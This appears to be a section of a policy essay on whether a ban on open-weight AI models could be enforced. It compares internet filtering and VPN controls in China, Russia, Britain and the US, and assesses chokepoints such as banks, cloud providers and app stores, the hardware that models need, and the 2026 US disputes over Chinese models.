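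A VPN also gets around traffic inspection, because the filter can detect only how much data goes to the VPN's server. To keep enforcing its list of forbidden sites, a government therefore has to block VPN servers, recognise VPN traffic by its pattern, or permit only VPNs whose operators cooperate. It can't easily ban all VPNs, because companies use the same technology to connect their offices. China and Russia both make exceptions for business.

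### China

Chinese rules from the 1990s require international connections to pass through state-approved gateways and let the police fine people who connect in other ways. Enforcement became much stricter in January 2017, when the industry ministry forbade companies to offer cross-border VPNs without its approval. Apple removed unapproved VPN apps from its Chinese store that summer, and in December a court sentenced a man who sold VPN access to five and a half years in prison. Batke and Edelson write in *IV. Evading the Locknet* that users rarely suffer serious penalties, but that the exceptions are so arbitrary that nobody can judge the risk. Businesses can use approved VPNs, but the government can almost certainly monitor what passes through them.

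China's national filter, the Great Firewall, blocks addresses and domain names and inspects traffic. It also looks for traffic that resembles a VPN's, then connects to the suspected server to see how it responds. Several provinces have added their own filters. Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System* names Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian, where the company Geedge Networks built systems that detect VPNs.

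Internal Geedge documents that became public in 2025 provide the best evidence of how well China's filtering and VPN bans work. *Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026) examines the company's weekly reports on two of Xinjiang's three main internet providers from January to July 2023. Foreign traffic averaged just over 4% of the traffic entering and leaving the region and never reached 6%. From this, the paper estimates that only a few percent of Chinese internet users have a VPN, approved or not. Earlier estimates ranged from about 30% in 2015 and 2018 to about 3% in 2022. VPN use may be higher outside Xinjiang, because the region is the most heavily policed in China and people there have been harshly punished merely for having WhatsApp on their phones. But even if VPN use elsewhere were two or three times as high, it would probably still be below 10%.

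Blocking is only part of the reason people in China mostly use domestic apps. Many don't look for a way past the filter because they have little need to. Chinese apps do most of what foreign ones do, and in the Geedge reports the five most popular domestic apps had 25 times as many users as the five most popular foreign ones. A company that provides tools for getting past the filter told researchers that people in China "almost never accidentally stumble upon a website that's censored".

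People who do want to get past the filters often succeed. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 3,431 active underground services selling access to the outside internet. Many of these services also censor their customers. The researchers tested 15, and 12 blocked the websites of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

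Nine years after the 2017 crackdown, the authorities are still adding controls. China Digital Times' *使用即违法* ("Using it is illegal", 2026) lists measures that universities, hospitals and government offices have taken since September. Some have warned that using a VPN is illegal or suggested reporting people who use one, and others have bought equipment that links monitored traffic to real names.

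### Russia

Russia began with a weaker system. From 2012 the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, kept a list of banned sites and left thousands of internet providers to block them in their own ways. Even this was fairly effective. In a 2020 study summarised by Lantern, which makes a tool for getting past filters, Ramesh and colleagues tested 98,098 listed sites from 14 home connections. Nine connections blocked more than 90% of the sites, and all 14 blocked at least 49%.

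The system failed in April 2018, when Roskomnadzor tried to block the messaging app Telegram, which kept switching to new addresses at Amazon and Google. The regulator blocked millions of those companies' addresses and disrupted many unrelated businesses, but Telegram kept working. Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026) describes the 2019 law on filtering equipment as a response to that failure. Meduza and Human Rights Watch report most of the steps in this table.

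| Date | New rule or proposal |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Internet providers must block every site on a national list |
| November 2017 | VPN services must block the listed sites too, or providers must block the VPN services |
| March 2018 | Providers may not tell customers how to reach a blocked site on the page that announces the block |
| November 2019 | Providers must install filtering equipment supplied by the state |
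| July 2022 | Providers that fail to send traffic through the equipment face fines of up to 5 million rubles (about $62,500), and repeated violations can bring up to three years in prison |
| March 2024 | Nobody may spread information about ways around the filter |
| June 2026 | Russian hosting companies may not rent servers to VPN services that bypass the blocks |
| Proposed, October 2026 | Hosting companies would check who their customers are and why they need a server, and each internet user would have a limit on foreign data |

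The equipment required since 2019 sits inside the providers' networks, but Roskomnadzor controls it. In *TSPU*, Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues (2022) tested four million Russian internet addresses from outside the country and found more than a million of them, in 650 networks, behind at least one of these devices. About 70% of those addresses were within two network steps of a device. Russia installed this equipment close to its users in less than three years, whereas China spent decades building its filter at the main junctions of its network. Having many competing internet providers therefore doesn't prevent a country from building a national filter. Russia also made the market easier to control in 2024 by raising providers' licence fee 130-fold, to a million rubles.

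The equipment lets Roskomnadzor block things that aren't on the public list. By October 2024 it had blocked at least 197 VPN services, and it blocks at least seven of the most common kinds of VPN connection, though not equally in every region. Human Rights Watch cites estimates that about half of Russians do not know how to use a VPN. Some providers have let customers bypass the filter, deliberately or through carelessness. Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026) describes court cases in which Roskomnadzor found that a blocked site, usually YouTube, still opened on a provider's network. In every case with a recorded verdict, the court fined the provider.

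Filtering has also disrupted lawful services. In February 2024, users across Russia lost access to messaging apps and the main government services website, and a member of parliament said the next day that Roskomnadzor had been adjusting the filter. When the authorities began blocking Cloudflare addresses in March 2025, the language-learning app Duolingo and the streaming site Twitch stopped working for many people. Four days later, users reported that they couldn't open the app of Sberbank, the country's largest bank. According to *Why VPNs in Russia go down by whole subnets* (2026), an article on a VPN review site, Roskomnadzor has been blocking whole ranges of hosting companies' addresses since August 2026, often 256 addresses at a time, which affects any other customer in the same range.

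The filter is cheap enough that the government's budget is no obstacle to building such a system. Russia plans to spend a record 60 billion rubles on it over three years, or about $1.70 per person a year at the 2025 exchange rate, compared with the $140 Bostrom estimated for his system of universal surveillance. Outages and slower connections cost businesses and users much more than the government spends.

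Russia is the clearest example of an enforcement-need slope in the histories covered so far. People used VPNs to get past the blocklist, so the government regulated VPNs. When VPN services refused to cooperate, it blocked them, restricted information about them and then barred them from Russian servers. But the government's aims also grew. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, it blocked Facebook, Instagram and hundreds of news sites, and it would probably have wanted a stronger filter for that even if nobody had evaded the old one. Russians also had no real chance to vote against any of these steps. Russia's experience therefore supports the technical claim that a filter people can evade requires ever broader controls, but it is weak evidence about what voters in a democracy would accept.

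### The blocking of Hugging Face

China's filter has also provided the closest thing to an experiment in keeping out AI models. In May 2023 a Chinese user reported that Hugging Face was unreachable. The site came back soon afterwards but has been blocked since at least September 12, 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*. It hosted more than 365,000 models at the time. *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China* (Matsakis, 2023) quotes a Hugging Face spokesperson as saying "there's not much we can do against government regulations for now".

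Developers in China could still get the models. HF-Mirror, a donation-funded project, copies Hugging Face, and its home page openly says it exists to help them download models quickly and reliably. ModelScope, run by the Chinese company Alibaba, hosts many of the same models. *P2P-Accelerated AI Model Downloads* (Madduri, 2026) calls it and Hugging Face the world's two largest model hubs. Some programming tools, such as MindNLP, offer the alternatives as standard options (*Use mirror to download models and datasets*). Chinese companies went on to publish the best open-weight models of 2026, so the block can't have deprived them of much. It may still have slowed students and small firms, but nobody seems to have measured downloads before and after the block.

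China probably never meant its block on Hugging Face to stop the spread of weights. The government wants a strong AI industry, and its filter mostly targets what people read and discuss. Hugging Face hosts discussion pages as well as models, and it is beyond the reach of Chinese censorship orders. The government could presumably close HF-Mirror at any time. By tolerating the mirrors and domestic hosts, it has moved much of the downloading from a foreign company to organisations that must obey it.

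A government that did want to suppress a particular model could use this arrangement to order domestic hosts to remove the file while the filter kept most people away from foreign copies. The Hugging Face case shows that blocking a foreign site does little if copies are freely available at home, but not how well a filter would work if the government also acted against those copies. Either way, the first step would be to order domestic hosts to remove the file, which any country can do without filtering its borders.

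In April 2024, a large Russian internet provider, TransTeleCom, was also blocking Meta's page for its Llama models. The page's name pointed to a Facebook server, so the provider had probably caught it while enforcing the ban on Facebook. *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) describes the block, which researchers found by testing more than 59,000 Russian name-lookup servers. They found no nationwide block on any of the AI sites they tested.

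### VPNs and age checks in Britain and the United States

Courts in France and Spain have ordered VPN companies to block pirate sites, but in Britain and the United States the debate over VPNs has mainly been about children. Since July 2025 Britain has required pornography sites and some other services to check their users' ages. VPN use jumped within days, because a VPN can make a visitor appear to be in another country, where the site may not ask for proof of age. In January 2026 the House of Lords voted to ban companies from supplying VPNs to children, and the government considered restricting VPNs to enforce its new rules on teenagers' use of social media.

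In July the UK government dropped its plan to restrict VPNs. *The UK drops its VPN restrictions plan* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government's own research had found that children used VPNs for privacy, not to dodge age checks, so ministers put the responsibility on platforms instead. TechRadar's *No, it's not age verification* says only that privacy was the top reason, so some children may still use VPNs to avoid the checks. The government apparently considered that amount of evasion tolerable.

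American states have considered a wider range of measures. In March 2025 Wisconsin's Assembly passed an age-check bill that would have made pornography sites refuse visitors who use VPNs, but senators removed that requirement in February 2026. Utah adopted a milder rule in 2026 that makes sites responsible for checking the age of anyone physically in Utah, even if they use a VPN, and forbids sites to encourage people to use a VPN to avoid the check. A Michigan bill introduced in September 2025 would go much further by requiring internet providers to monitor for VPNs and block them, but it has not become law.

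Most of these proposals placed limited duties on companies. A VPN seller can check its customers' ages without equipment in anyone's network, although adults would have to identify themselves before using a privacy tool. Utah's rule is stricter than it first appears because a site can't tell whether a VPN user is in Utah, so a cautious site would have to check everyone's age or turn away all VPN users. The rule against encouraging VPN use somewhat resembles Russia's rules on information, but it applies only to sites that must check ages.

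Only Michigan's bill would have led towards the Russian system, because providers would have had to inspect their customers' traffic to enforce it. So legislators in a democracy proposed such a system within months of age checks becoming common, over a much smaller danger than an engineered pandemic. But most of the proposals that went furthest in restricting VPNs failed, and Britain chose to apply its rule where it was easier to enforce. That counts against the fourth premise, that governments facing evasion will impose broad control.

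### Whether a ban on weights would lead to a national filter

A government that banned a model would probably start with the sites that host it. If a foreign site refused to remove the file, the government would next make internet providers block that site, and people would then use VPNs to reach it. Whether restricting VPNs would be worth the trouble depends partly on the size of the file.

The largest models are hard to download discreetly. A six-terabyte model contains about as much data as 850 hours of very high-definition video, and an internet provider can see that much data arriving even if a VPN hides the contents. But a business restoring its backups produces the same pattern. A compressed model of 20 gigabytes, small enough for a gaming computer, is no bigger than a few films, so a provider could not identify it by its size.

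A limit on foreign data would be more effective than inspection, because the network only has to count the data, which it can do even when the data is encrypted. In spring 2026 Russia's digital ministry asked mobile companies to charge customers extra for using more than 15 gigabytes of foreign data a month, according to Meduza's *Russia still hasn’t found an effective way to curb VPNs*. At the reported price of 150 rubles per extra gigabyte, downloading six terabytes from abroad would cost almost 900,000 rubles, or about $11,000. The ministry is now considering a limit that would apparently cover home connections too. But such a limit would also make foreign video and cloud storage expensive for everybody, and once one person had paid to bring in a model, others could copy it within the country without using any foreign data.

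People can also carry the file. Six terabytes fits on a portable drive, and a traveller who takes one on a 12-hour flight moves the data at an average of 1.1 gigabits per second, faster than most home connections. Cubans, few of whom had internet access at home, have for years used hard drives to pass around *el paquete*, a weekly collection of about a terabyte of films, television and software. To stop models from entering this way, customs officers would have to search every traveller's drives, and they couldn't read the encrypted ones.

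Like a takedown, a national filter would therefore stop casual users but not determined ones. That is enough for the Chinese and Russian governments, which built their systems to control what the public reads and says. They succeed if most people find the domestic alternatives more convenient. It would not be enough for a ban aimed at a few terrorists, because they would be among the people most willing to buy a drive from a smuggler.

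A ban on weights alone is thus unlikely to lead to a national filter. A democracy would have to impose the filter on everyone, over the objections of businesses that depend on VPNs, and it would work worst against the most dangerous users. The risk is greater if the government has already built the filter for another purpose. Meduza's *Russia says it's fighting scammers* describes how Russia's digital ministry put its latest VPN restrictions into a package of measures against telephone and online fraud. Similarly, a democracy that already restricted VPNs to protect children or football broadcasts could extend the restrictions to AI models with a short amendment.

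## Where enforcement is applied and how intrusive it becomes

A government that wants people to stop using an AI model can punish the developer for publishing it, forbid cloud companies to run it, or search people's laptops for it. The first two affect a limited number of firms, while the last affects everyone who owns a laptop. The third premise is that no narrow remedy would be enough, and the main reply is that a government able to enforce the limit through a few firms can leave ordinary users alone.

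### What makes a good chokepoint

The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) that governments can control the internet, which many people in the 1990s had thought impossible, and that they do so mainly through intermediaries with staff or property inside their borders. One of their examples is Yahoo, whose American auction site let French users buy Nazi memorabilia, which French law prohibited. In 2000 a Paris court ordered the company to keep French users away from those auctions. Yahoo said it could not do this, but it had a French subsidiary with assets that the court could seize, and in January 2001 it banned most such items from its auctions everywhere. Goldsmith and Wu accept that some people will always get around a law, but think it can still work if it makes the forbidden thing expensive or troublesome enough.

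Four questions help to decide whether a place in a supply chain is a good chokepoint:

1. Do few enough parties control it for a government to supervise them all?
2. Is it slow or expensive to go around?
3. Can those parties see the forbidden activity without watching much else?
4. Can they stop it without disturbing much lawful activity?

Italy's blocking of shared Cloudflare addresses failed the last test, since it cut off thousands of lawful sites along with the illegal streams.

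A rule enforced against only a few companies can still be intrusive. In *The Future of the Internet* (2008), the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain warned about devices that their makers can alter after selling them. In 2006 a Texas judge ordered EchoStar, a satellite television company that had lost a patent case, to disable the recording function in most of the affected boxes already in customers' homes. An appeals court put the order on hold, but EchoStar could have obeyed it by sending a software update, so an order to one company would have changed machines in a great many homes. A block on AI models could work the same way, because Microsoft, Apple and Google write the operating systems of most personal computers and phones.

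Companies at a chokepoint can also act without a law requiring it. In *Chokepoints* (2016), the criminologist Natasha Tusikov studied agreements under which companies such as Google, PayPal and eBay police the sale of counterfeit goods. Officials had pressed the companies to sign, but legislatures hadn't voted on the terms, and sellers who lost their accounts by mistake had little chance to appeal. In December 2010, Visa, MasterCard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret American diplomatic cables, although no court had found it guilty of anything. Enforcement at a chokepoint can therefore spare ordinary users from surveillance and still give officials a power that is hard to challenge.

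### The banks behind spam

Spam was hard to police in 2010 because its operators used hijacked computers in many countries and replaced websites as fast as anyone could close them. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for a part of the business that spammers could not replace so easily.

From August to October 2010, the researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam and related sources. Their software visited sites on the domains that accounted for 98% of those addresses and grouped pages that looked alike. Among the sites selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, they identified 45 sales programmes and shop brands, many of which paid spammers a commission. They then attempted 120 purchases, each with a new prepaid Visa card. Banks authorised 76 of them, and the card records showed which bank took the money for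 the seller.

Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods, weighted by spam volume. The Azerbaijani bank alone handled over 60%.

Other parts of the business were also concentrated, and one Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised site names. But a new name could cost less than a dollar and a rented server as little as $30 a month, so losing either would have delayed the sellers only briefly. A new bank account took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks knowingly accepted such customers. The researchers kept buying for four months after the study and found only one new bank. Many programmes still used the same bank, and those that had moved mostly went to others already on the list.

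Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks on the list, which a few undercover purchases could keep up to date. They didn't test what would happen if the accounts closed. Brand owners and card networks soon tried a similar approach, using test purchases to get sellers' accounts closed. *Priceless* (2012), by several of the same researchers, found that persistent complaints seriously hurt many sellers.

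Banks could put similar pressure on anyone who sells access to a forbidden AI model. Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. But people don't need a bank account to post weights for free or download them. A payment rule could keep a forbidden model from becoming a business, but it would do almost nothing to stop hobbyists or spies.

### TikTok, 2024 to 2025

In April 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of TikTok, its video app, by January 19, 2025. Otherwise, app stores could no longer distribute or update the app in the United States, and hosting companies could no longer support it there. A company that broke the law could have owed up to $5,000 per user, or in theory $850 billion for TikTok's about 170 million American users. The law placed no duty on the users, who could keep the app on their phones and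 open it.

The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17. The following evening TikTok stopped working in the United States, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. It came back about 14 hours later, after President-elect Donald Trump promised that companies supporting it would face no penalty. He suspended enforcement on his first day in office and extended the suspension several times. Apple and Google waited until February 13 to restore the app. In January 2026 ByteDance handed most of the American business to a new company with mainly non-Chinese owners.

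A threat against a few companies took a service used by half the country offline overnight, without a national filter or a search of anyone's phone. This is strong evidence against the third premise for hosted services, but weaker evidence about whether people would have stayed away, because the shutdown was short. Hundreds of thousands of Americans had already joined another Chinese app, RedNote, in the days before the shutdown. The episode is also relevant to the fourth premise, because the government had a working chokepoint and chose not to use it.

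TikTok could disappear so quickly because it needs servers to send out new videos. A downloaded model needs no server except the one its user runs. A similar law for weights, such as those proposed for American hosts of Chinese models, could make a model harder to obtain or rent, but existing copies would keep working.

### Control points for AI models

The table lists the places where a government could enforce a limit on AI models. The numbers are rough.

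| Control point | Parties | What someone must monitor | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | About 20 makers of leading open-weight models | Models awaiting release | Foreign releases, leaks and copies already made |
| Chip maker | A handful of designers, and one manufacturer for most advanced chips | Sales and resale of data-centre chips | Chips already sold, smuggled chips and most gaming cards |
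| Cloud provider | Three giants and perhaps a few hundred smaller firms | Who rents many chips and, under stricter rules, what they run | Private servers, foreign clouds and small models |
| Model repository | Two large sites and many mirrors | Uploaded files | Torrents, private transfers and disguised copies |
| Business user | Millions of firms, a few thousand of them large | Software that each firm uses | Individuals, criminals and firms that nobody reports |
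| Network | Thousands of internet providers, with a few large ones in most countries | Everybody's traffic | Encrypted downloads and portable drives |
| Personal device | Billions of machines, most of them using three companies' systems | Programs and files on everybody's machine | Older machines, other operating systems and disguised models |

The figure for developers comes from two lists by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which together name 17 organisations. One is its comparison of open-weight models from November, and the other, *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, covers small ones. Seventeen organisations are few enough to supervise, but more than half are Chinese, so no single government has power over them all.

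Cloud providers are harder to assess because they sell two different services. Some offer a particular model and charge for each request. Artificial Analysis listed about 19 such hosts for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. These hosts know which model they are running, so they could obey a ban without looking at customers' data. Providers also rent out bare servers, on which customers install whatever they want. The provider knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but not necessarily which model is in memory, and some AI chips can encrypt that memory so that the provider can't read it. To enforce a ban on a particular model on these servers, the provider would have to inspect customers' private work, including that of hospitals and banks. Identity checks are much less intrusive, but they mainly help investigators after something has gone wrong.

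Enforcing a duty on business users would resemble enforcing software licences. Software companies have long used audits and rewards for informers to find firms with unlicensed copies. Nobody would have to inspect home computers, and most large firms would obey a ban on a model because a lawyer told them to, but the people most likely to misuse the model would ignore the ban.

Some critics of hardware controls would also impose rules where people use AI. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* argues that policymakers should focus less on denying people chips and more on cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools. This makes sense for hosted models, but the essay also predicts that open-weight models will improve, and a provider can't monitor someone who runs one at home. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the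 Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export rules can still work after a developer publishes the weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". The right chokepoints depend largely on the hardware a model needs.

### How much memory a model needs

The minimum fast memory a model needs, in bytes, is its number of weights multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters for the model that preceded K3.1 Pro. At four bits each, they need

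2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

Accelerators, the chips that data centres use for AI, often have 80 gigabytes of memory each, so 1,400 gigabytes of weights need at least 18 of them. The text that the model is working on needs additional memory. AMD, a chip maker, puts the actual download at about 1.56 terabytes, which would need 20 accelerators.

The same calculation for a model with 27 billion parameters gives

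27 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 billion bytes, or 13.5 gigabytes.

Compressed files are usually somewhat larger than this because some of the weights are stored with more digits. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*, used a 16.8-gigabyte compressed version of a model this size. The uncompressed model takes up 55.6 gigabytes. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold the compressed version.

The cloud is therefore a chokepoint for Kimi K3, since hardly anyone has 18 accelerators at home, but not for the 27-billion-parameter model. Some groups could still run Kimi K3 without the cloud. Newer accelerators have more memory, so fewer are needed, and AMD ran the model on a single server with eight of them. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a criminal gang or a government could afford but a hobbyist could not.

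Cheaper machines are getting close to running Kimi K3. In July 2026 a Hugging Face user described linking 16 DGX Sparks, small desktop computers made by Nvidia, and planned to run the model on them. Each has 128 gigabytes of memory, so together they hold about two terabytes. They cost about $4,000 each when they went on sale in 2025, or about $64,000 for all 16. At half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.3, the model that produced working attacks on Firefox, needs about 377 gigabytes for its 753 billion parameters, so four of these computers could hold it.

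A very patient person could run Kimi K3 on even less hardware, using an ordinary computer with the weights kept on a drive. The model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the computer would need to read in 52 gigabytes per token. At ten gigabytes a second, each token would take about five seconds, and a long answer of 22,000 tokens would take more than 30 hours. Keeping often-used weights in memory would speed this up, but it would still be far too slow for a hacking campaign that requires millions of tokens. It might be fast enough for someone who wants a few answers about making a poison.

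### How quickly capabilities reach laptops

The most expensive MacBook Pro had 128 gigabytes of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article published on Hugging Face by a member of the site, tracks the best open-weight model that this laptop could run over that period. The model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, rose from 10 to 47. A model that scores 40 isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 20, so the article overstates the gain when it calls this more than two doublings of intelligence. The scores are also for uncompressed models, and compression typically lowers them by a few points. Even so, the improvement is large, and it came almost entirely from better models and better compression.

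In August 2026 Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) compares it with two much larger open-weight models that scored only one point higher. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (DeepLearning.AI) gives the score for Kimi K3. The memory figures below are the minimum at four bits per weight.

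| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | 80-gigabyte accelerators | Score, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | 850 GB | 11 | 53 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 5 | 53 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1, or a laptop | 52 |

Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which runs on a server with five accelerators, in June. About two months later, Qwen3.8-27B achieved almost the same score on this index while running on a laptop. The Next Web's *Alibaba's new small model runs on a laptop* notes that Qwen3.8-27B also matched GPT-5.6 Luna, a hosted OpenAI model, and cites a count of more than three million downloads in the first three days.

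Such scores probably exaggerate how quickly small models catch up. Developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests, and Epoch AI suspects that makers of small models do this more than others. It therefore cautioned that its August 2025 estimate for models that run on gaming cards, a lag of a year or less, might understate the lag in real use. *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight models of all sizes with closed models on 17 tests. The open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

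The gap also widened when Artificial Analysis adopted harder tests. On the version in use in November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives that model 20, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and GLM-5.3 32. The larger models are newer, which explains part of the difference, but the small model was evidently further behind on difficult work than it appeared from its August score.

Small models have improved again since then. By December, two models with 35 billion parameters or fewer, Qwen4 35B A3B and Inkling 2 Mini, had reached 300 points on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, the scale Raschka used, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These general scores don't show when a particular dangerous ability will reach a laptop. A small model might write good software long before it can find a new way into a well-defended network, so a government would have to test for the specific ability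 it cares about.

Judging by these figures, a rule enforced only at cloud providers could keep a given ability off home computers for a few months to about a year. That might be long enough to fix important software, but a rule meant to last would eventually have to cover personal devices.

Cloud providers would still matter for large operations. The Next Web reports that when Willison asked Qwen3.8-27B for a simple picture on his own hardware, the model produced more than 22,000 tokens of reasoning and took 21 minutes, though he could have lowered its default effort setting. A single laptop is enough to plan one attack, but someone who wants to run thousands of copies at once, for example to search for flaws in every hospital's network, needs many chips and will usually have to rent them.

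## Banning published models: recent laws and proposals

The first American controls on model weights applied only to weights that developers kept private. In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exemptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. Anyone could still publish weights, because officials judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks for the time being.

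The rule also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, since restricting a model achieves little when a better one is freely available. Toner worries about rules that have to cover more people every year, but this exemption would have released closed models from the rule as open ones caught up. At the lag Raschka measured in December 2026, a leading closed model would have needed a licence for about three months.

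The controls on weights were due to take effect on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said would stifle innovation and burden companies. The episode provides no evidence about enforcement, because nobody had time to evade the controls. It is slight evidence against the fourth premise, political escalation, because one administration accepted an obvious gap in its rule and the next abandoned the rule instead of closing the gap.

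### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on July 27. American companies were already choosing Chinese open-weight models because they were cheaper, and this one ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. A few days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that officials had considered four measures against such models in 2025:

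- The Commerce Department could add Chinese AI developers to its Entity List of foreign organisations that nobody may supply with American technology without a licence.
- The NSA and the White House's cybersecurity office could publish a warning about Chinese AI developers.
- The president could order American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
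- The Commerce Department could restrict the models under its powers to protect supply chains.

All four would have worked through companies and would not have reached copies on people's own computers. The Entity List restricts what people may send to a company, not what they may download from it, so Axios overstates the effect of a designation when it describes it as effectively cutting off American access to a developer's models. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, yet in July 2026 the American company Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in at its own systems. Supply-chain powers are stronger. In 2024 the Commerce Department used them to ban sales and updates of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, though people who kept using the software broke no law.

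Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped all four measures in 2025. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was threatening sanctions. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. He also defended open-weight models and ordinary distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. This distinction would have let the government punish one developer for theft without restricting open weights in general.

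The theft may not explain much of Kimi K3's quality. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) points out that Fable 5 had been available only briefly. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a senior OpenAI employee, who also doubted that distillation could account for the model's performance. Sanctions might also have faced a legal obstacle. The emergency-powers law behind most sanctions exempts "informational materials", though it is unsettled whether weights qualify. Judges relied on that exemption in 2020 to block an earlier attempt to ban TikTok.

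Companies that depend on open-weight models objected within days. JP Schnapper-Casteras describes two of their letters in an essay for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies signed the first. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who replied used open-weight models in their products. Nvidia organised the second, and Microsoft and Dell signed it. OpenAI and Google added their names a few days after it was published, but Anthropic did not.

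SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a separate position. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights. He wanted controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently powerful model, open or closed.

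Masnick replied that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. That is an unfair description of the testing proposal, which would not affect most models. But a compulsory test would be harder for an open-weight model to pass than for an equally capable hosted one, because users can remove its safeguards. For the most capable models, applying the same test to both kinds could come close to a ban on publishing. Both sides also had a financial interest, since Anthropic sells access to hosted models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones.

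The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that senior administration officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After the outcry, they decided to focus on making American models more competitive instead.

In August the White House completed a framework for developers to voluntarily submit closed models for review before release. It has not published the document, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports an explicit statement that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. MacCarthy calls the framework voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses may face export controls. The government had shown in June that it was willing to use such pressure on hosted models, when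 it caused Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline temporarily.

The retreat resembles the end of the encryption controls, when foreign competition and a rich industry also worked against restriction. It is weaker evidence against the fourth premise than it looks, because the government never adopted a rule for people to break. The dispute shows how hard the first step is in America, but a government that had already taken it might behave differently.

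### Developments since August

In July, Uren also noted reports that Beijing was considering export limits on new open-weight models. He thought a government that dislikes disorder would not tolerate for long the free distribution of hacking tools with removable safeguards. Beijing has not stopped the strongest releases since then. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on schedule in November, and Americans could download them.

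A Chinese limit on publishing models would be much more effective than an American one. So many of the main developers are Chinese that the Chinese government could stop most of the leading releases by ordering about ten companies not to publish, before anyone outside them had a copy. An American ban could not stop a Chinese model before its release. MacCarthy therefore thinks the United States should seek China's cooperation, and that it would have more leverage if foreign developers had to pass American safety tests to sell in the American market.

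Other Americans would rather compete with the Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes giving the leading American developers the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against theft and security threats. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. Good legal substitutes would also make a later ban on a particular Chinese model easier to enforce, at least against ordinary users.

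### Whom a ban would stop

The usual objection to banning a published model is that people around the world share the file within minutes. Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, argues that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while attackers abroad would still download the model. MacCarthy, who quotes Peng and teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls a general ban on open-weight models a terrible idea, but he wants the government to test powerful models and ban the ones that fail.

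He replies to Peng that attackers need somewhere to get the weights and something to run them on. He says the US can regulate Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a ban would push a forbidden model into the same underground markets as stolen credit cards. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School who writes about AI at work, adds that governments can regulate businesses too. Both accept that some people would evade a ban, but point out that imperfect bans on guns and on images of child abuse are still worth having.

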